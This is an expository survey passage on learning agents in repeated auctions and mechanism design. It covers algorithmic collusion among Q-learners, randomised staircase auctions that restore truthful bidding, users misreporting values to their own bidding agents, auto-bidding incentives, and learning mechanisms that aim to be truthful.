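Exp3 is a form of multiplicative weights for agents that see only what their own bid earned. It divides each payoff by the probability that the agent would make that bid, so the payoff from a bid made once in a hundred auctions counts a hundred times as much. On average, each bid therefore gets the same credit as if the agent had seen what every bid would have earned.

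Some advertising exchanges reported losing revenue after they moved to first-price auctions, but this need not indicate collusion. Bichler and colleagues note that the firms that bid for advertisers often try to maximise the return on what they spend, $(v-p)/p$, rather than the profit, $v-p$. In a second-price auction, the truthful bid is still dominant for such a firm, because winning brings a positive return exactly when the price is below the valuation. In a first-price auction, the firm bids much less than a profit-maximiser would. With two bidders, valuations uniform between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, a firm with a valuation of 1 bids about 0.25 in equilibrium, compared with 0.5 for a profit-maximiser. Revenue would therefore fall after the switch even if every agent had learned its equilibrium bid.

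### Estimates that go wrong together

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that Q-learners can fail to learn even a strictly dominant choice, one that is better than every alternative whatever the others do. Two agents each have 2 units and decide whether to keep them or invest them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally between the agents, whether or not they invested. If the factor is 1.8, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

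| | The other agent invests | The other agent keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 3.8 | 2 |

Keeping the money always brings 0.2 more. Nevertheless, when the growth factor was high, Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners spent most of their time investing.

While both agents invest, each estimates that investing is worth 3.6 per round (leaving aside future rounds). Occasionally, one experiments with keeping its money and gets 3.8, so it eventually switches to keeping. The other's payoff then drops to 1.8, and it soon switches too. Both now get 2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they update them in almost every round. They rarely invest any more, so their estimates for investing stay near 3.6. Before long, investing looks better to both, and they return to it at about the same time. They seldom invest alone for long enough to learn that it brings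 only 1.8.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but each agent's payoffs depend on what the other does, so their estimates go wrong in the same way and at the same time. To analyse the process, they replace the random learning steps with a smooth average path. For agents that start with the same estimates and a growth factor of $g$, they find that the cycle can persist whenever the agents experiment less than

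$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

of the time. For a factor of 1.8, that is two thirds of the time, whereas researchers usually set the rate at 10% or less.

The underlying cause is that the agents learn about some actions much faster than others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent learns its dominant strategy, whatever algorithms the others use, if it updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. If the strategy is only weakly dominant, the proof also requires that the others never entirely stop making any of their possible choices. Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction fails this condition because the high bidder stops bidding below 0.5. The low bidder's feedback in that auction already includes what every bid would have earned, so better feedback could not help it.

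### Splitting a market

The same kind of cycle can appear in a second-price auction. Banchio and Mantegazza simulate two advertisers that compete for three search keywords: each advertiser's brand and a neutral keyword. An ad attracts a click with probability 1 on the advertiser's own brand, 0.6 on the neutral keyword and 0.2 on the rival's brand. Each advertiser draws a new value per click between 1 and 2 for every auction, and the reserve price is 1. The agents always bid their true values, so they learn only which keywords to bid on.

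Bidding on all three keywords (the two brands and the neutral one) is a dominant strategy, since winning at a price below one's value always brings a profit. The Q-learners learned to do this in more than half of the 50 runs, but in 18 runs they split the market, with each bidding only on its own brand and the neutral keyword.

| Keywords the two advertisers bid on | First advertiser's average payoff | Second advertiser's average payoff |
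|---|---|---|
| Each leaves the other's brand alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the first bids on all three | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Both bid on all three | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An advertiser that starts bidding on its rival's brand gains only 0.03, while the rival loses 0.33 and soon responds by bidding on everything too. Both then earn 0.30, but their estimates for the earlier split are still high, and they eventually return to it together. The advertisers misreport only by not bidding on each other's brands, so an auctioneer who compared their bids with their valuations would find every bid truthful.

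Whether this happens outside simulations is less clear. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that any number of Q-learning firms can keep prices above the competitive level when they set prices repeatedly and experiment for a limited time. It gives conditions for this result and a lower bound on its probability. But according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that experiment enough do not collude in a standard pricing model, and there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

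### Telling agents what other bids would have earned

Banchio and Mantegazza's remedy is for the organiser of a truthful mechanism to give each agent enough information to calculate the payoff from every report it could have made. The agent can then update all its estimates at the same speed.

The simplest way to let agents work out what other reports would have earned them is to publish everybody's reports. But this could make deliberate collusion easier, and in a large auction the agents might have to solve a hard optimisation problem to use the information. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the least an organiser can reveal for this purpose is a menu, which lists the outcomes the agent could have had and their prices, given what the others reported. In an auction of one object, the menu is a single number, the lowest bid that would have won. Google now gives its bidders this number.

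With several objects, the menu is only slightly longer. Suppose a search engine uses VCG to sell two advertising slots, one that brings 100 clicks and one that brings 80, and the two winners bid 10 and 8 per click. A losing bidder needs only these two bids to work out what each slot would have cost it. The smaller slot would have cost $80 \times 8 = 640$, and the larger one $640 + 20 \times 10 = 840$. If the bidder values a click at 5, the slots are worth only 400 and 500 to it, so it can see that it was better off losing.

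Publishing the bids could also bring the low prices back. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that bidders might switch to algorithms that remember recent bids, and such algorithms could use the published bids to take turns winning.

### Restoring a strict incentive

An agent cannot learn from feedback to bid truthfully if it would have lost with any sensible bid. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem affects all deterministic truthful auctions, meaning those that don't pick the winner at random. In the paper's setup, two multiplicative-weights agents have fixed valuations, and the winner would profit if both bid truthfully. If the runner-up learns no faster than the winner, the runner-up's average bid stays below its valuation however long the auctions continue.

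The outcome depends on a race between the two agents. The winner takes about $1/\eta_W$ auctions to give up its losing bids, where $\eta_W$ is its learning rate. During that time, the runner-up's true bid builds up a lead over its other bids that is also proportional to $1/\eta_W$. With a learning rate of $\eta_R$, the runner-up turns this lead into a weight for the true bid that is greater than the others by a factor of roughly

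$$e^{\eta_R/\eta_W},$$

leaving out constants. If the two agents learn equally fast, the factor is about 2.7, so the runner-up goes on making many other bids. If the runner-up learns ten times faster, the factor is about 22,000, and it almost always bids truthfully. But a seller cannot count on this. If the agents' learning rates are set before their valuations are drawn from the same distribution, the runner-up will fail to learn the truth at least half the time.

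The auction's rules can solve the problem if they make the truthful bid strictly better than every other bid, whatever the rivals do. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that all mean-based no-regret agents then learn to bid truthfully, at any learning rates. One rule of this kind is their staircase auction. The seller picks one of the two bidders by tossing a coin, ignores the other's bid, and gives the chosen bidder the object with a probability equal to its bid, which must be between 0 and 1. Payments that make this truthful amount to drawing a random price between 0 and 1 and selling to the chosen bidder if its bid is above that price. A chosen bidder with valuation $v$ that bids $b$ earns on average

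$$vb - \frac{b^2}{2},$$

which is largest at $b=v$. With a valuation of 0.5, it earns 0.125 by bidding 0.5, 0.12 by bidding 0.4 and nothing by bidding 0. The low bidder now has a reason to prefer 0.5 even if its rival always bids 1.

The staircase auction often gives the object to the wrong bidder or to nobody. When two bidders with valuations of 1 and 0.5 bid truthfully, it brings the seller only 0.31 on average, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction. The seller can limit this loss by using the staircase auction in a small, randomly chosen share of the sales and a second-price auction in the rest, and the truthful bid is still strictly best. If a tenth of the sales are staircase auctions, the seller receives about 0.48 once the agents have learned to be truthful, compared with 0.27 in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation.

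According to Myerson's theory, no auction brings the seller more revenue than a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price if human bidders understand the rules and their valuations come independently from the same well-behaved distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that when the bidders are learning agents with uniformly distributed valuations, such an auction earns less than the theory predicts, and the gap does not close with more auctions. A randomised auction can close it in the long run.

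### What the randomness costs

Over a limited number of auctions $T$, the seller has to decide how much randomness to use. Suppose it uses the staircase auction in a share $q$ of the sales. The agents need about $\sqrt{T}/q$ auctions to learn to bid truthfully, and the seller may lose revenue in all of them. It also loses revenue in the roughly $qT$ sales that use the staircase rule. The total,

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{q} + qT,$$

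is smallest when $q = T^{-1/4}$, and the loss then grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can do better, apart from constants and logarithms, if the seller has to use the same rules throughout.

The seller loses less by running only the staircase auction at first, for a period roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, and then switching permanently to second-price auctions. The low bidder again gets almost no evidence after the switch, but by then it has learned to bid its true value and has no reason to change. The loss now grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, and no schedule of truthful auctions can improve on that rate. For a million auctions, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

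These figures leave out the number of possible bids. In Aggarwal and colleagues' guarantee for the two-stage schedule, the bound on the loss also grows with the square of that number, because closely spaced bids earn almost the same. With 100 possible bids, the bound is smaller than the number of auctions only after about 100 million auctions. A large advertising exchange runs that many quickly, but the valuations also have to stay the same throughout. If they change from one auction to the next, the seller may not need the staircase auction, because the low bidder sometimes meets a rival it can beat. Feng and colleagues found that no-regret agents in second-price auctions learn to bid truthfully under those conditions.

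The seller must also fix the date of the switch in advance, so that the agents' bids cannot affect the rules they face later. A seller that is not limited to truthful rules can exploit the agents' learning. Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a seller can take almost everything the object is worth to a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm and is free to bid above its valuation. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) presents no-regret algorithms for bidders that limit how much revenue an auctioneer can extract in this way.

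## People who report their values to their own bidding agent

In the experiments above, researchers gave each agent its valuation. In a real auction, the valuation belongs to an advertiser or some other user, who has to tell the agent what to aim for. Only the user then has private information to report. This resembles one of the cases Yang and colleagues have in mind, in which firms train AI systems and release them into a shared market. Each firm has a valuation before its agent starts to learn, so the honesty constraint applies to what the firm tells the agent.

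*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users are often better off misreporting their values to their own bidding agent, even though the agent would seem to need accurate instructions to serve them well.

### The game between users

In their model, each user $i$ has a true type $s_i$, such as a valuation, and gives the agent a report $p_i$, which may differ from it. The agents then play the same game, for instance an auction, for $T$ rounds. Each agent learns to do well according to the report it received, but the user judges the results by the true type:

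$$U_i(s_i, p_1,\dots,p_n) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i,\mathbf{a}^t).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^t$ is the actions of all the agents in round $t$, and $u_i$ is the payoff from a single round. The reports affect the payoff only by changing the actions. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game between users manipulation-free if no user gains by misreporting when the others report honestly. This is weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

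A no-regret agent does well against its rivals' actual play, but the rivals are learning too, so their play depends on what this agent does. A user who misreports their values makes the agent respond less well to its rivals, but the user can still gain if the rivals change their behaviour enough.

Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two competing firms, rescaled here to larger units to make it easier to follow. The price of a good is 120 minus the total quantity produced, and each unit costs either firm 60 to make. Each firm tells its agent a unit cost, and the agents learn how much to produce.

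| Costs reported to the agents | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 (honest) | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 (equilibrium) | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

If the first firm understates its cost to its agent, the agent produces more. The price falls, but the second firm's agent produces less, and the first firm's profit rises. If both firms understate their costs, both earn less than if they had reported them honestly.

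Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with a dominant strategy in the underlying game can still gain by misreporting to their agent, if they would do better by committing to a different action and letting the rival respond. The misreport serves as that commitment because the agent keeps acting on it in every round.

### Exaggerating in a second-price auction

Kolumbus and Nisan also studied this game in repeated auctions. Suppose two users have multiplicative-weights agents in a second-price auction, and the object is worth 0.4 to the first user and 0.5 to the second. If both users report their values honestly, the first user's agent loses almost every auction and earns practically nothing.

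The first user now tells the agent that the object is worth 1. The agent learns to bid above 0.5 and wins. The second user's agent becomes the low bidder. An agent that always loses does not learn to bid its full valuation, so the average price is about 0.27, and the first user gains about 0.13 per auction. Against a rival that bid 0.5 every time, the same exaggeration would have cost the first user 0.1 per auction.

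The second user cannot easily win the object back, because they would have to report more than 1 to make the first user's agent the low bidder. If they report a very high value, the price is close to half of the first user's report, or 0.5, which is all the object is worth to them. The object can therefore stay with the person who values it less.

Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria of this kind. In each, one user reports the highest valuation possible, and the other reports a valuation below a limit that is less than twice the first user's true valuation. An honest report may be among the loser's best choices, but so are many others. Kolumbus and Nisan do not predict the seller's revenue because it depends on which of these reports the loser picks.

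Aggarwal and colleagues show that mixing in some staircase auctions also helps here, because each agent then learns to bid the valuation its user reported, regardless of the other reports. If the first user reports 1, they now pay 0.5 in most sales for an object worth 0.4 to them. A user's possible gain from misreporting approaches zero as the number of auctions grows.

### Honesty in first-price auctions

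In a first-price auction, these agents drive bids up to about the lower reported valuation, so the sale works like a second-price auction for their users, and honest reports are best. If the first user reports 1, they win at about 0.5 and lose 0.1 each time. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two mean-based agents whose bidding settles down, apart from gains from misreporting that vanish in the long run. Users of these agents can therefore safely be honest in a first-price auction, where ordinary bidders have a reason to understate their values, but not in a second-price auction.

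This safety does not extend to first-price sales of several advertising slots. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two slots, one bringing a full click and the other half a click, and two users who each value a click at 1. The higher bidder gets the better slot, and each user pays their own bid per click. The agents tend to outbid each other in small steps until the price reaches half of the lower reported valuation. At that point, the agent with the lower report does better by bidding zero and taking the worse slot for free.

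In equilibrium, one user reports an extremely high valuation and the other reports about 0.54. The second user's agent then bids zero almost all the time, so its user gets half a click for free. The first user's agent gets the full click at an average price of about 0.17. The two users keep 1.33 of the total value of 1.5, leaving the seller 11%. The seller would have received 31% with honest reports and 33% in the equilibrium of a single auction.

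Each user would prefer to be the only one who exaggerates, but if both exaggerate, both lose money. These figures come from a formula for the agents' bids. The formula closely matches the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the agents must bid this way.

Users may also be able to influence the result by paying rivals. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), users can instruct their agents to pay rival agents for particular actions. In one example, two agents learn to act selfishly and earn 1/3 each. If the first user's agent offers the other slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate, the other agent learns to cooperate, and the first user earns almost 1.67 after the payment.

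In auctions, users can pay a losing agent for bidding low. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that users have a reason to do this under both first-price and second-price rules. The seller's revenue can shrink towards zero in second-price auctions. It stays positive but low in first-price auctions with two users, so a rule that lets users safely report their true values may still earn the seller little.

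### Budgets and target costs

More than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding*. They don't have to tell the software their valuation. In Target CPA bidding, for example, an advertiser sets the average amount it wants to pay per conversion, such as a sale, and Google's software chooses bids to get as many conversions as possible (Google, *About Target CPA bidding*). With other bidding agents, the advertiser sets a budget.

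Such instructions link the auctions. If the target is €10 per sale and the agent gets one sale for €4, it can pay €16 for the next and still meet the target. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, explain why a truthful rule in each auction does not give advertisers a reason to report their targets honestly. When an advertiser changes its target under a second-price rule, its agent's new bids change what other advertisers pay. Their agents then adjust their bids in all the other auctions, and the market may move to a new equilibrium. An advertiser that demands a higher return on its spending can end up with more value from its advertising.

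In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) assume that advertisers want as much value as possible without exceeding their true budget or target cost. They call an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible if, in every equilibrium, an advertiser does best by reporting that constraint honestly. Neither the first-price nor the second-price auction meets this standard.

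The second-price example has four advertising slots and two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49. Each agent picks a single multiplier and bids its advertiser's valuation for each slot times that multiplier.

| Slot | Value to first advertiser | Value to second advertiser | Winner if the first reports 20 | Winner if the first reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | first | first |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | first | first |
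| 3 | 30 | 25 | second | first |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | second | second |

If the first advertiser reports its true budget of 20, the agents can settle on multiples of 0.7 and 0.91. The first advertiser then gets slots worth 42.1 and pays 19.11. If it reports a budget of 10, its agent can no longer afford this, and the agents can settle on multiples of 1 and about 0.22. The first advertiser then gets slots worth 72.1 and pays only 10.

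The first agent's higher multiple raises the prices its rival faces. The second agent pays 20 for slot 4, and paying another 30 for slot 3 would put it over budget. It therefore gives up slot 3 and bids so little overall that the first advertiser gets three slots cheaply.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that every other truthful auction has the same weakness if it treats bidders alike and gives the same allocation when all bids rise by the same factor. First-price auctions do meet the standard if every agent has to bid a single multiple of its advertiser's valuations. But this is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so advertisers might try to get around the restriction, for example by splitting a campaign into several with different constraints.

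Reporting truthfully is also best in both standard auctions when there are two advertisers and their valuations rise and fall together closely enough from slot to slot. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have less reason to misreport when competition is intense for every slot.

### Weaker standards for honest constraints

In the four-slot example, an honest budget of 20 can also lead to the better outcome, since multiples of 1 and 0.3 are stable too. An advertiser therefore cannot tell in advance which outcome its report will produce. Liaw and Zhu (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that the original standard is very strict. It requires the worst outcome of an honest report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any misreport, so a report with two possible outcomes would fail the test even when compared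 with itself.

Liaw and Zhu propose two more consistent comparisons. A cautious advertiser compares the worst outcome of each report, and an optimistic one compares the best. They prove that with target costs, honest reporting is at least as good as misreporting under both comparisons in second-price auctions if agents can choose a separate bid for every slot. The same holds for two advertisers whose agents each bid a single multiple of the valuations. They consider only misreports below the true target, because reporting a higher target could make the agent overspend.

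The result for separate bids is less reassuring than it sounds because its proof uses equilibria in which winners make unlimited bids. Such bids are harmless to the winners only as long as nobody else raises the price. The result for single multiples is closer to how these agents bid in practice, but it covers only two advertisers.

Some advertisers cannot report their preferences honestly because the available settings cannot express them. For example, an advertiser may value its thousandth click less than its first but be able to enter only a budget and a maximum bid. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, conclude that incentive compatibility "does not apply" in this case. Yang and colleagues say much the same about simulations, but for a different reason. The advertisers here have fixed, private preferences and only lack a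 way to state them.

Feng and colleagues instead study how well the market works when advertisers choose their settings strategically. In the simplest first-price case, two advertisers compete for one kind of slot, and each gets a share of the slots equal to its share of the total budget. Against a rival with a budget of 1, an advertiser needs a budget of 9 to get 90% of the slots and 99 to get 99%. The high cost of winning nearly all the slots limits how far one advertiser can crowd out another.

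Feng and colleagues measure the result by adding up what each advertiser would be willing to pay for the slots it gets. In any equilibrium in which advertisers do not randomise their settings, this total is at least half of the highest possible. If they do randomise, or do not know one another's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter. The guarantee depends on advertisers being able to set budgets. If they can set only a maximum bid, the share of the highest possible total that the market achieves may shrink in inverse proportion to the number of advertisers.

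### A formula for the gain from misreporting

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general formula for what a user can gain by misreporting to an agent that follows a fixed rule. Suppose the agent turns a report $t$ into a bid $\pi(t)$, and let $B$ be the set of bids that some report would produce. If $U(b \mid v)$ is the average payoff from a bid of $b$ to a user with valuation $v$, then

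$$\max_t U(\pi(t)\mid v) - U(\pi(v)\mid v) \;=\; \max_{b\in B} U(b\mid v) - U(\pi(v)\mid v).$$

The left side is the misreport gain, and the right side is the gap between the best bid the user could have got from the agent and the bid an honest report produces. The two are equal because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bid from $B$. Reporting honestly is therefore best exactly when the agent turns an honest report into the best bid in $B$.

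An agent that bids the reported valuation in a first-price auction gives its user a reason to lie. If the user values the object at 0.8 and the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 1, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$ and earns $(0.8-b)\,b$ on average. An honest report leads to a bid of 0.8, which earns nothing. The best report is 0.4, which earns $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so the misreport gain is 0.16. If the agent instead bid half of the reported valuation, an honest report of 0.8 would produce the best bid, and the user would have no reason to lie. In a second-price auction, the user has no reason to lie to an agent that bids the full reported valuation, but does have a reason to lie to one that bids half of it.

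An agent can have a misreport gain of zero and still bid badly. An agent that always bids 0.1 gives its user no reason to lie, because no report changes the bid. But it earns only 0.07 on average in this auction, less than half of what a bid of 0.4 would earn.

If an agent bids exactly the value its user reports, the user cannot gain by misreporting in a second-price auction but can in a first-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse for their learning agents. Dube presents both results as cases of the same formula, in which the way the agent bids determines in which auction the user can gain by misreporting. However, the formula holds the rivals' bidding rules fixed, while Kolumbus and Nisan's agents adapt to one another.

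In their second-price example, when the user with a valuation of 0.4 reports it honestly, the rival's agent ends up bidding between 0.4 and 0.5. If those bids stayed the same when the user reported 1, the user would win at an average price of 0.45 and lose 0.05 per auction, so the formula would give a misreport gain of zero. The actual gain is about 0.13, because the rival's agent learns to bid less. Applying the formula to such agents would require treating the whole learning process as the rule that turns reports into results, and comparing the long-run payoff from every possible report.

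## When the rules are learned from the agents' behaviour

In the auctions discussed so far, the bidders' agents learn while the seller's rules mostly stay the same. If the designer also learns, it changes the rules in response to what participants do, which gives them a reason to act in ways that lead to rules that are better for them later.

Suppose a seller offers two identical objects, one after the other, to a buyer who values each at 1. The seller gives away the first object whatever the buyer bids, then uses that bid as the price of the second. Each sale is truthful on its own, because the bid doesn't affect what the buyer gets or pays in the first, and the second has a fixed price that the buyer can take or leave. But over both sales, a buyer who honestly bids 1 gains only 1, from the free object, whereas bidding 0.1 would lower the second price to 0.1 and raise the total gain to 1.9.

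Even if the seller published both rules in advance and kept to them, the buyer would still do better to bid 0.1. The two sales together form a single mechanism that is not truthful.

### Setting prices for a patient buyer

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising. Many auctions for advertising space attract only one bidder, so the seller's revenue depends entirely on its reserve price. The same advertiser may buy thousands of times a day, so the seller has many chances to learn what that advertiser will pay.

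A seller might use a no-regret algorithm to set the price. If the buyer accepts any price below its valuation, the algorithm learns to charge almost the full valuation. But if the buyer refuses every price above 0.01, the algorithm learns to charge 0.01. It still has no regret, because no other fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who behaves like this. Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

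One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. Suppose the seller has 100 objects, each worth 0.8 to the buyer, and cuts the price by 10% each time.

| Buyer | Price at which it starts buying | Objects bought | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.73 | 97 | 70.7 |
| Gives each round 20% less weight than the one before | 0.53 | 94 | 50.0 |
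| Gives all rounds equal weight | 0.09 | 77 | 6.8 |

The patient buyer gives up 23 objects and gains 54.8 in total, compared with 6.9 for the truthful buyer. The impatient buyer also waits for a lower price, but only briefly.

Let $T$ be the number of rounds and $T_\gamma$ the sum of the weights the buyer gives them. $T_\gamma$ is about 5 for the impatient buyer and 100 for the patient one. With a suitable percentage, the seller's loss is at most roughly proportional to $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that a broad family of algorithms that only lower their prices cannot avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{T}$. It also gives a better algorithm, which discourages the buyer from refusing prices below its valuation.

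However, Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes a loss of at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer is fully patient, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof treats the whole series of sales as a single sale, much like the proof of the revelation principle. A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 can always behave as if it were 0.3, so the seller faces the same honesty constraint as in a single sale. Against a patient buyer, the seller does no better by learning than by repeating a good one-off sale.

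The seller could get honest answers by picking every price at random. Even a patient buyer would then accept exactly the prices below its valuation, because its answers would not affect later prices. The seller would soon know the valuation, but the buyer would stop answering honestly if the seller planned to use it to set later prices.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are often impatient. For example, an advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release. They propose an algorithm for such buyers that, in each phase, tests each price a fixed number of times, then sells at the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie during the selling rounds, because its decisions in them do not affect future prices. It may lie during the testing rounds, but the more of these there are, the more profitable purchases it has to turn down to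 do so.

Some evidence of strategic behaviour comes from real auctions. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, who found that strategic bidding in search advertising had reduced the seller's revenue.

### The cost of exact truthfulness

A designer may also have to learn something the participants do not know. In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) consider an auction in which each advertiser knows what a click is worth to them, but nobody knows how often people will click on each advertisement. The advertisers bid once, the search engine shows one advertisement in each of $T$ rounds, and the advertisers pay at the end.

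Without private valuations, this is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner has to balance trying uncertain options against using the one that looks best. Good algorithms do both at once, and their total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with always showing the best advertisement, grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

Payments make this difficult because, as in the second-price auction, what an advertiser pays depends on what would have happened if it had bid less. A lower bid might have led the search engine to show a rival's advertisement in round 10, and clicks on that advertisement could have changed what the search engine showed in later rounds. But the search engine can't determine whether anyone would have clicked on an advertisement it didn't show.

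Babaioff and colleagues require honesty to be best whatever the others bid and wherever the clicks fall. For two advertisers and a mechanism without randomness, they prove that the bids then cannot affect which advertisement appears in any round whose clicks influence later choices. The search engine has to explore first and use the bids only afterwards. If it explores for $K$ rounds, it loses up to about $K$ during that time, and its errors cost roughly $T/\sqrt{K}$ afterwards. The total,

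$$K + \frac{T}{\sqrt{K}},$$

is smallest when $K$ is about $T^{2/3}$, and the loss then grows at the same rate. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. With more than two advertisers, the proof needs an extra condition.

The loss is smaller under weaker requirements. In 2015, Babaioff and colleagues designed a randomised mechanism in which honesty is best on average and the loss is again about $\sqrt{T}$. Narahari's *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) keeps the mechanism deterministic but ignores losses from advertisements almost as good as the best one, and the remaining loss grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

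*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) studies a similar problem in a market where companies bid to answer a user's queries with their language models. The platform does not know how good each company's answers are, and the companies learn their own costs only by answering. The platform sends some queries to every company that might be good enough, regardless of its bid. It awards the remaining queries mainly by price, and the winner's payment does not depend on its own bid. A company that doesn't know its rivals or how many queries will come gets the best guaranteed profit by bidding its current estimate of its cost. This is weaker than a dominant strategy, since another way of bidding might earn more against particular rivals.

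### What "asymptotically truthful" means

Honesty is even harder to secure when participants must report what the designer is trying to learn. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that rents out computing power. Customers cannot say in advance what each level of service is worth to them, but they can report how well it worked after using it. They can therefore lie in every round, and may accept losses now to get better service or lower prices later.

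The proposed method alternates between two phases. In the first, customers try every level of service for free and report their experience. In the second, the company spends a number of rounds applying the VCG formula to its estimates of the customers' valuations. These VCG phases get longer, so the company spends a shrinking share of its time on free trials.

Kandasamy and colleagues call a mechanism asymptotically truthful if the average gain per round from any dishonest strategy shrinks to zero, whatever the other agents do. If $U_i^\pi$ is agent $i$'s total payoff from a dishonest strategy $\pi$ and $U_i$ is its total payoff from honesty, then

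$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[U_i^\pi-U_i]}{T}$$

must have a limit of at most zero as $T$ grows. In their mechanism, the total gain grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, leaving out logarithms. If it were exactly $T^{2/3}$, an agent could gain 100 by lying over 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. Over a million rounds, it could gain 10,000, but only 0.01 per round.

The total gain from lying can therefore keep growing. Kandasamy and colleagues think it reasonable to expect honesty when the benefit of lying is negligible, especially from people who are unsure of their own valuations. But an agent trained only to increase its reward will lie for even a small gain if it finds one.

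The guarantee may also be too weak to be useful over a realistic number of rounds. Kandasamy and colleagues simulate ten agents competing for one object over 3,000 rounds. In a market of this kind, their formula gives an upper limit of more than 6,000 on the gain from lying, while an agent that got an object worth 1 for free in every round would gain only 3,000. The real gain from lying may be far smaller, but the formula does not rule out any lie until the market has run for much longer.

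Asymptotic truthfulness also limits only how much an agent can gain by lying, not how much others can lose as a result. Kandasamy and colleagues prove separately that total welfare approaches the best possible level, but their proof assumes that every agent is honest.

The company can estimate valuations from the free trials alone or from the reports in every round. Using all the reports gave better results in the simulation, but the guarantee for that version requires the other agents' reporting to be stationary, meaning that their reports about a given level of service always come from the same distribution. Learning agents do not meet this condition while their policies are still changing.

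*Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* extends these ideas to decisions that affect later rounds of the same episode, where the seller knows neither the agents' rewards nor how its actions change the world. To calculate VCG payments, the seller needs to know how well the others could have done without each agent. The best policy without agent 3, for example, may lead to situations that the seller would never reach while serving everyone. The seller therefore first explores for about $T^{2/3}$ episodes without charging anyone, seeking the situations it knows least about and ignoring the rewards that agents report. It then plans and sets prices. An agent's total gain from lying again grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$.

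### Honesty in every round

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) aims for honest reports throughout the learning process, because a designer that learns from lies may set worse rules and encourage more lying. It considers people who label images for an organiser who doesn't know the right answers. The organiser pays each person according to whether their label agrees with someone else's.

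Suppose half the images show cats and half show tigers, two workers are each right 90% of the time, and looking at an image costs a worker 0.1. Two honest workers agree 82% of the time. If the organiser pays each of them 5/32 when they agree and charges them 5/32 when they disagree, an honest worker earns 0.1 on average, which exactly covers the cost of looking. A worker who guesses without looking earns nothing on average.

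But if the workers are right only 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of images, and an honest worker earns about 0.056. This no longer covers the cost, so the worker stops looking. An organiser who is unsure of the workers' accuracy can avoid this by offering more. With a payment and charge of 1, an honest worker would earn 0.36 before costs.

Han and colleagues first check workers' answers against known ones, then set payments high enough to keep workers honest despite the organiser's uncertainty. The organiser reduces the payments as it learns how often workers agree. With high probability, honesty is each worker's best strategy in every round, provided the other workers are honest too. Over $T$ rounds, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, and no method that meets the same requirements can make it grow substantially more slowly.

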